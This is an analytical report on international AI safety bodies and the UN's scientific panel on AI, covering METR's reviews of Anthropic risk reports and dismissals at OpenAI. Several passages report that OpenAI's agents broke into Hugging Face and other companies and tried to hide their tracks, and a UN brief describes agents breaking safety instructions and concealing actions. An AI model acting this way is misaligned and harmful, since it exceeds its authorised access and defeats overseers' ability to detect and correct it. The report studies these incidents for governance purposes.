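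Researchers can agree more easily on what to study than on what is true. A scientist who considers loss of control far-fetched can still support research into better tests. In places, the 2026 edition goes beyond research priorities and makes forecasts. It reports a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models will spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. It also states that a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible "within months or years". The people who agreed on these forecasts were a selected group who had met to discuss research priorities.

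*Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's post on the OECD's AI blog, calls the first edition of the Consensus "a significant international milestone". The best evidence that the project will last is that a second edition exists. When a panel discussed priorities for the next 12 months, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chose updating the Consensus and improving testing tools, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The organisers hope the text will guide research funding, but it commits nobody to spend anything. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research would not create those incentives.

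### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues are smaller than the Singapore meetings and more political. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one in October 2023. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British host of policy conferences. The Safe AI Forum, another non-profit, now runs the series.

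The Venice meeting of September 2024 is a good example of the method. On the first day the scientists discussed subjects such as early warning thresholds and how to verify that a country is keeping its promises, then wrote and signed a statement based on the discussion. On the second day they presented it to a group of policymakers and other experts that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). In Beijing earlier that year, the scientists had taken their text to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though this account comes from the organisers, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

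| Dialogue | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Governments and researchers to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control |
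| London, 2026 | States to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Signing a statement is a clearer commitment than being listed as a contributor, because a signatory endorses the whole text. Geoffrey Hinton and Yao both signed the Shanghai statement, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. Bengio joined the Shanghai meeting remotely.

Participation seems to be by invitation, and the same people return. Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton the second and third, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. All four founders also sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so agreement between the two bodies partly reflects their overlapping membership. The statements are strong evidence that some of the most eminent computer scientists in China and the West share a set of fears, but much weaker evidence of what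 the field as a whole thinks.

It is harder to show that governments acted on them. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Beijing red lines would prohibit, among other things, AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Companies and governments adopted thresholds for intolerable risk a little later, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the start of that work on AI to commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The timing is consistent with the red lines having influenced these thresholds, but does not prove that they did.

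By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked into companies and tried to cover their tracks. On a plain reading, these were the kind of deceptive systems the Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build, but the signatories could respond only by issuing another statement.

The London text improves on its predecessors in one respect, because it contains a prediction that anyone can check in mid-2027. Its signatories predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Scientists who date their warnings can lose credibility by being wrong, which is a good reason to take those warnings more seriously than undated ones.

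Researchers can also circulate a letter instead of holding a meeting. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Six companies had signed a White House accord a month earlier, but it had no formal means of enforcement, and the scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough. bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, did not sign. A letter gathers more names than a three-day meeting, but nobody has to answer LeCun's argument, because people can only sign the letter or ignore it.

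### Should a conference look for consensus?

In October 2025, Bommasani argued that NeurIPS should take on the job of forming consensus because of its reach and reputation. More than 16,000 people attended the 2024 conference in person, and Google Scholar ranks NeurIPS seventh among all scientific venues by citations. The alternatives each have a problem, since the International AI Safety Report already takes more than 100 people many months to produce, and AI summits change direction with the politics of the governments attending.

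He suggests three pilots, which are meant to be cheap enough to abandon:

- a standing working group that deliberates all year and reports at a special session of the conference;
- a one-year track for papers that help to form consensus, such as surveys of expert opinion or analyses of why studies conflict;
- a main-stage debate on a disputed question, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

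The last pilot looks like the best place to start. Language technology researchers ran a comparable survey in 2022, on questions such as industry influence and fears about advanced AI. Repeating the questions after a debate would give some idea of whether arguments change anyone's mind. If they don't, a year-round working group is unlikely to change minds either.

Legislators have already created a demand for this kind of consensus. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has settled what that is. Researchers could say which tests measure what they are meant to, how much each costs, and where no good test exists. Jackson and colleagues found the same gap in the EU's code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling by companies without defining it. They held a workshop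 on the subject with 22 experts, which produced an organised list of open questions, as planned, so even a well-prepared group may need several rounds to reach answers.

Bommasani expects some NeurIPS members to object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that he has chosen questions where scientific expertise matters more than ideology. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. The point about measurement is stronger than the comparison with climate science, because climate scientists had decades to study a system whose basic physics was not changing, while AI researchers have to assess models that are out of date within a year.

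The most serious objection is about money. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and that company researchers help lead it. He believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison isn't convincing, because a paper can be given to another reviewer but NeurIPS has no similar way to remove its dependence on sponsors. If a working group concluded that the safety tests the sponsors favour were worthless, NeurIPS would have to publish that and then ask the same companies for funding the next year.

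He also warns that parallel efforts can harm consensus formation, which aims at one collective view. The warning is now more awkward for his own proposal, because the Singapore Consensus has a second edition and the UN has its panel.

### Consortia that companies pay for

Three longer-lived bodies show what happens when industry funding is part of the design.

| | Who pays | Who decides | Best-known output |
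|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, founded 2023 | The member companies | The member companies | Guidance on safety tests; an agreement to share information on threats |
| MLCommons, founded 2020 | Members, mostly companies | Working groups of engineers from companies and universities | MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware |
| Partnership on AI, founded 2016 | Companies and charitable foundations | A board with members from companies and non-profits | Guidelines on AI-generated media |

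Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Anthropic cited the Forum's information-sharing agreement in its Hiroshima report. The Forum's influence on other bodies has grown. Its director, Chris Meserole, was one of more than 100 contributors to the first Singapore Consensus and sat on the 14-person steering committee for the second.

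MLCommons has produced the most widely adopted technical work of the three. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Intel submit results to its MLPerf benchmarks, and rival companies inspect one another's submissions before publication. In December 2024 MLCommons released a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how they respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. It keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

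Critics accuse such bodies of capture, meaning that members shape the output to suit themselves. The accusation is weakest where members compete, since Nvidia's rivals would object to a speed test that favoured Nvidia. It is strongest where members share an interest. For example, stricter requirements for testing before a release would raise costs for every member of the Frontier Model Forum.

The consortia respond to this criticism mainly by giving outsiders a role. When the Forum and several donors set up a fund for safety research in 2023, a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants at first. The founders of the Partnership on AI promised non-profits as many board seats as companies. The digital rights group Access Now still left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Equal seats give critics a vote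 on what the Partnership publishes, but not on what Google or Microsoft does.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic

METR comes closer than any of these bodies to judging a particular company from outside. It has reviewed several published reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models.

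METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports have varied. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that there was a very low risk of two Claude models acting on their own to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was still revising the text and expected to publish something close to the second. In May METR (2026) was much harsher about another report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

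Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great damage. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

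This verdict is more useful than "low risk" alone because the reason for the low risk affects how long it will last. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but a lack of ability lasts only until a more capable model arrives, which may be soon. In a separate study that autumn, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An official reassured by the October review would need to check again within months.

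Outside review is also limited because reviewers see evidence that the public can't. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for giving a reviewer inside access, since no other outsider could have known, but it also means that other outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the text. But METR said that the published version of the autumn study lacked some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk.

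A reviewer's remit can also leave out the most serious problem. METR's October review covered the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report. The Next Web thought the report's most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For 11 months, filters meant to stop Claude helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors.

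In October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as its own employees. The company had kept working with METR after the harsh verdict in May, so METR apparently doesn't need to flatter Anthropic to get access. But "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell's firm sells security services and would benefit from a larger market for audits, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute. Anthropic itself had compared the arrangement to bank examination, and large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

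### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator working inside a company needs employees who will explain its records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic had done.

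At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

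OpenAI gave a different account. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say which information or which policy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that.

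Both sides describe contact between the researchers and an outside safety group, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules in doing so and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence, which OpenAI has not published. A company may fairly dismiss somebody who leaks its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing the case. But OpenAI could have told the three in writing what they had done, and by Korbak's account it didn't.

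The dismissals can hinder outside evaluation whoever is right about them. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and nervous engineers who aren't sure what counts as sensitive will tell METR less. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help METR more than another promise of access.

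### Working by permission

Nobody has a duty to answer any of these bodies, and no group of governments gave them a mandate. The Dialogues' signatories chose themselves or one another. When METR found in May that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion, the company was free to carry on as before or to stop inviting METR.

Their funding is uncertain. Singapore's government could decide not to host a third meeting, and the Dialogues have needed new partners in almost every city. METR avoids company payments by relying on donors, who can lose interest. This matters because researchers can draft a risk model at a workshop, but someone has to revise it every time a developer releases a more capable system. Jackson and colleagues concluded from their workshop that progress in modelling AI risk depends on institutions that can maintain and update the models, as well as on independent evaluation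 and rules about who may see which evidence.

A right to see models would strengthen evaluators' position more than money would. METR learned that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked only because Anthropic had let it see the examples. A company with a more serious problem to hide could refuse. The 400 scientists who wrote in October wanted independent oversight of advanced models while developers still keep them cut off from outside networks. Only governments could make that compulsory. Government institutes don't have a right to see models in most countries either, but their states could legislate for one.

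## How do these bodies and the UN's AI panel affect each other?

The UN's scientific panel on AI and the bodies outside the UN share people and evidence, but they cooperate little officially. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which took one of its central ideas from that report. The OECD and the UN announced in 2024 that they would work together on assessments, but they have published no joint assessment since. Governments also disagree about whether the UN should assess AI at all.

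### The UN panel's first year

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The panel writes a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and presents it at the Dialogue, and it can publish briefs on particular subjects in between. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and the panel cannot cover military uses of AI.

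More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

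The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so delegates had five days to read it. The UN released the summary in its six official languages but initially offered the full text only in English and French, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

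Neither governments nor UN officials approve the panel's text. The members claim only "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. UN University staff help with the drafting but answer to the panel on content. Governments can still influence what the panel studies, because its members have said they will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and accept new tasks from member states.

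The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief gives two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable.

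The panel released the brief unedited so it would be ready while world leaders were in New York. The Finnish-led call for stronger human control of AI came out the same day, but governments must have negotiated it earlier, so the brief probably didn't prompt it.

### Four shared members

At least four of the UN panel's 40 members have also been involved in the safety report. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers to the 2026 report, according to the list of contributors that Bengio and colleagues published. TechRound reported that Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel.

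Some links are looser. Qinghua Lu, the UN panel's Australian member, has written papers with Liming Zhu, who represents Australia on the safety report's advisory panel, and the UN panel cites two of those papers.

Bengio's position matters more than the number. If both bodies warn about loss of control, a minister may treat the warnings as independent even though Bengio helped to shape both. The safety report's rules give him the final decision on its text. He has much less power at the UN, where he is one of 40 authors and shares the chair with a journalist whose main concern is the integrity of information.

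Some critics think his influence shows anyway. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They think this reflects the research interests of its most prominent members. The complaint is overstated, since most of the seven chapters of findings deal with subjects such as health, jobs, human rights and children. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel never explained how it chose its priorities, so outsiders can't tell how much its membership influenced them. Dignum is not an opponent of the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

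### What the panel took from the others

The preliminary report has 386 references, and a count of them shows how much the panel relied on each body.

| Source | References | What the panel used it for |
|---|---|---|
| UN bodies, such as UNESCO | More than 30 | Human rights, children, education, development |
| OECD | 11 | Incidents, market concentration, AI adoption, disinformation, schools |
| International AI Safety Report | 3 | The evidence dilemma, dependence on developers' tests, alignment, biological risks |
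| The Network | None | One mention in the text |
| G7 and the Hiroshima Process | None | Nothing |

The OECD's 11 entries cover eight different works, because the panel lists one school survey three times and a disinformation study twice. Only five of the 11 are mainly about AI, so the panel used the OECD largely as a general source of statistics.

The panel also seems to have borrowed its description of AI systems from the OECD without citing it. It describes them as machines that "infer from inputs how to generate outputs", with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness, which closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition. The panel added "actions" to the list of outputs, which makes sense now that agents are common.

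The OECD has published a list of its contributions that the panel referred to: its AI Index, its incidents monitor, its policy observatory and the Global Partnership on AI. Including the Partnership is generous, because the panel mentioned it only in a list of venues for discussion, each of which it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The panel also got the name wrong, calling it the "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", apparently because it misread the initials GPAI. The OECD left out its papers on competition and disinformation, although the panel used them to support specific claims.

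The panel cites the 2026 safety report in seven places, more often than the three references suggest. The most important idea it took from the report was the evidence dilemma. The governance chapter is more balanced than the summary because it acknowledges that governments acting now rely on weak science, but it still doesn't mention the risk of getting stuck with bad rules.

The panel hardly used the Network's work. It mentions the Network once, under a name its members had dropped seven months earlier. This is surprising, because the panel warns that safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, and the Network's members had tested this in ten languages. The panel cited academic papers instead.

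METR's data on task length underlie the OECD's scenarios, which the safety report drew on, and the panel charts the same data. If the data were misleading, all three would be misleading in the same direction. Tucker and colleagues make the related objection that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. That is fair for the companies' own figures but less so for METR, which doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations.

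The same studies haven't always led to the same conclusions. On jobs, the panel compares a 15% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers and the panel gives no age group for the Danish one, so age may explain part of the difference. The safety report's comparison of Danish data with American data on overall employment is better, and an official who reads both assessments might notice the problem.

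### Who covers which subjects

Bengio and colleagues took a risk by leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to assessments such as the UN panel's, because the panel had no members until nine days after they published.

It has worked for some of the four subjects. The panel covers discrimination and privacy at some length. It briefly summarizes the effects on the environment, says that nobody measures them in a standard way, and plans a separate brief. But it mentions copyright only twice, in passing, and reports no findings on it. A culture ministry that needed findings on copyright would not get them from these two assessments and would have to go back to the 2025 safety report.

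The panel did not leave frontier AI to the safety report in return. It wrote at length about agents and cyberattacks, and chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief. Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest exception. The safety report has a full section on them, while the panel lists misuse by non-state groups as a gap in the evidence and treats any military aspect as outside its mandate.

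UN officials deny that the panel duplicates other work. The United Nations describes it as the first global scientific body devoted exclusively to AI and contrasts its continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That contrast is unfair to the safety report, which has had two full editions and several updates since 2024. The panel does differ from the report in that the General Assembly appointed its members and its mandate includes AI's benefits. But its claim to permanence is weaker than the UN suggests, because it depends on voluntary donations just as the safety report depends on the UK.

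The panel could also complicate efforts to find a permanent international host for the safety report. The UN would now be an obvious candidate, but moving there could mean accepting the limit on military subjects and losing a chair who can settle disputes about wording.

### Official ties

Before the panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described a "hodgepodge" of bodies interested in assessing AI, including the OECD and the new AI institutes. It said the UK-led report had achieved a lot in a short time, but had a narrow scope and involved few of the relevant parties.

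On 22 September 2024, the UN and the OECD announced closer cooperation on AI. It would focus on regular scientific assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations' *UN and OECD announce next steps in collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, spoke of combining the OECD's technical abilities with the UN's global reach. In its review of 2024, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, the OECD promised more news in early 2025.

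There is little sign of what followed the agreement. The OECD's public list of its input to UN work on AI contains two submissions, one from March 2024, before the agreement, and one from April 2026, and no joint assessment. Officials may well cooperate in ways that don't appear on the list, but the OECD would probably have included a joint assessment.

In its April submission to the Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered the UN its AI principles, the Hiroshima reporting framework and a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for making AI trustworthy. These could save poorer governments a lot of work. The offer also suits the OECD, which would rather the UN build on OECD instruments than write competing ones.

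The most regular official link is through the safety report, because the UN and the OECD both nominate members of its advisory panel. The UN panel has no equivalent seats because its members serve as individuals. The UN staff who act as its rapporteurs come from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, not the OECD.

Rich countries have funded the panel, however. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, all OECD members, and the Omidyar Network Fund, set up by eBay's founder. Japan is funding a UN process while promoting its own Hiroshima Process, so it evidently doesn't see the two as alternatives. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel hasn't disclosed how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They say this isn't evidence of capture, but they want donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money goes to a particular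 output.

The UK tried to influence how the panel works. At the vote on the members, its delegate urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The UK had done this for the safety report in 2024. The panel's preliminary report came out without such rules, which is one of the main complaints of Tucker and colleagues.

The G7 and the panel have mostly ignored each other. The panel's report doesn't mention the G7, and in October G7 ministers looked to bodies other than the panel for technical work on frontier AI.

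### The vote on the members

The United States let the panel's founding resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. It did ask for one that day on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and it cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

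By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. It demanded a vote on the list of panel members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states didn't vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

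The panel can't regulate anything, but a scientific body's work can help lead to regulation. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate treaty two years later. An American official could also point to the panel's September brief, which suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the delegate's own list of things the UN should do began with peace and security.

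The United States also declined to back the safety report and the Paris declaration, so its objection isn't only to the UN. It has stayed in the Network, where its standards agency helps write the methods. This suggests that Washington is most comfortable in technical groups where it has a lot of influence. Two American researchers, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on the UN panel.

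Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the member Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the member had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank that the delegate did not name, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest.

One passage in the preliminary report shows why such links matter. The panel states that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. It doesn't name the product or its developer, but it cites a magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. There is no evidence that the panel's Russian member added the claim, and the claim may be accurate. But the UN doesn't publish the interests that members must disclose, so readers can't check for conflicts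 of interest themselves.

### Why China prefers the UN

China says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that the UN should be the main place to discuss AI governance. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. At the vote in February, its delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, as a "core issue".

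China also has practical reasons. It is outside the G7, the OECD and the Network, so the UN is the only body on this list where it has a right to take part. It can usually count on support there from the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, which negotiates jointly with China on many subjects. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), emphasizes that the report's authors come from all five of the UN's regional groups.

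In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to support the UN's work by sharing technology and aligning rules. Yet it would give China, as host, some of the advantages that members get from the Paris-based OECD, so the proposal is somewhat at odds with the argument against exclusive groups. Much would depend on who could join and who set the agenda.

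China has taken part in alternatives to the UN panel that admit it. It has a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel, and Chinese companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

### What developing countries want

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and concluded that "whole parts of the world have been left out". The preliminary report repeats a figure from the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The figure is probably out of date, because the Global Partnership and other groups have since admitted more countries, but the imbalance remains large.

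Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in August 2025, said that AI's benefits depend on a fair international framework with equitable access, and warned other governments not to mistake the group's flexibility for giving up its priorities. Uruguay made a similar case for the group in February 2026 and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The UN's accounts do not show either delegate attacking the OECD or the G7 by name. Developing countries object that they receive finished rules from bodies in which they had no say, and that those rules deal more with the risks of advanced AI than with access to it.

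The UN panel partly fills this gap in representation. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while Kenya is the only African member of the Network and the OECD has none. However, 21 of the panel's members come from OECD countries. Some members also work outside the countries they are listed under. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, is at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, is at Carnegie Mellon. They may know the needs of those countries well, but their appointments add less to research capacity there than a reader of the list might assume.

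The panel also addressed the substance of the complaint, arguing that a country can have access to AI without any control over its standards and safeguards, and that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It describes a UN platform for continuous discussion as "one promising option" for including everybody. This comes close to a recommendation in favour of the UN, which created the panel, although the panel isn't supposed to make recommendations.

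### Japan's outreach through the Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 in response to the charge of exclusiveness. About a third of UN member states belong to it, and members can take part in meetings about putting the G7's principles and code into practice.

Japanese officials present the Hiroshima Process as one step in a series of AI governance efforts that includes the UN's. At a forum in June 2025, the former Japanese official Yoichi Iida traced AI governance from early discussions in 2016 through the OECD's principles and the Hiroshima Process to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to set up the panel. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) records the session. In February 2026, the OECD and Japan's communications ministry presented the Process's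 reporting framework at India's AI summit, in an event held with the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

The case for this approach is that the code already exists and companies are reporting under it, whereas the Dialogue has only begun. A small country can use the code now without negotiating anything. But the Friends Group doesn't give its members what the Group of 77 asks for. They had no part in writing the code, and G7 governments would decide on any change to it. Companies in some member countries can't submit a report. Opening the framework to them would be a simple way to make the outreach more convincing, and the OECD could do it without waiting for the UN.

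## What do these bodies do better than the UN, and what worse?

Supporters of the bodies outside the UN usually argue that these bodies are faster, better informed and less political. Supporters of the UN reply that it includes everyone and will outlast any one government's support. The evidence is clearest on access to AI models, because only bodies outside the UN have tested unreleased ones. The UN's reputation for slowness is only partly deserved, since most of the delay came before its scientists first met. The UN has the broader membership, though its lead is smaller than its 193 member states would suggest.

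### How long each body took

| First output | Mandate | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2018, when a committee agreed to form the expert group | May 2019 | 12 |
| G7 code of conduct | May 2023, at the Hiroshima summit | October 2023 | 5 |
| International AI Safety Report, interim edition | November 2023, at the Bletchley summit | May 2024 | 6½ |
| UN panel's preliminary report | September 2024, when UN members promised to set up the panel | July 2026 | 21 |

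The OECD and the G7 had an easier task than the other two, because officials can agree on principles or a code without reviewing any research. The last two rows are more comparable, because both are provisional reviews of evidence by independent experts. The UN's review took about three times as long.

The UN panel and Yoshua Bengio's team worked at a similar pace once they could start, and nearly all of the difference in total time comes from politics. Governments took 11 months to turn their promise of a UN panel into a resolution. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". Choosing the 40 members took another five and a half months, and the panel then finished its report in four and a half. After Bletchley, Britain issued working rules within three months,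 and Bengio's team then had about three and a half months before the UK government (2024) published the interim report on 17 May.

Britain moved quickly because it didn't negotiate. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that it set the procedures unilaterally. Britain gained some of that speed by giving up legitimacy, since the countries on the advisory panel had no vote on the rules.

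The UN won't have to repeat the founding negotiation every year, but it is taking longer to produce a full report. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. If it arrives in time for the second Global Dialogue that May, it will come 32 months after the original promise, whereas the first full safety report came 15 months after the Bletchley summit.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

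A standing panel can react quickly once it exists. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*. The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the break-in. G7 ministers issued their chair's statement on frontier AI a month later, and it only reported a discussion.

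Bodies with direct access were faster still. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute described how agents behaved in its own tests, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published their review of OpenAI's internal environment, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

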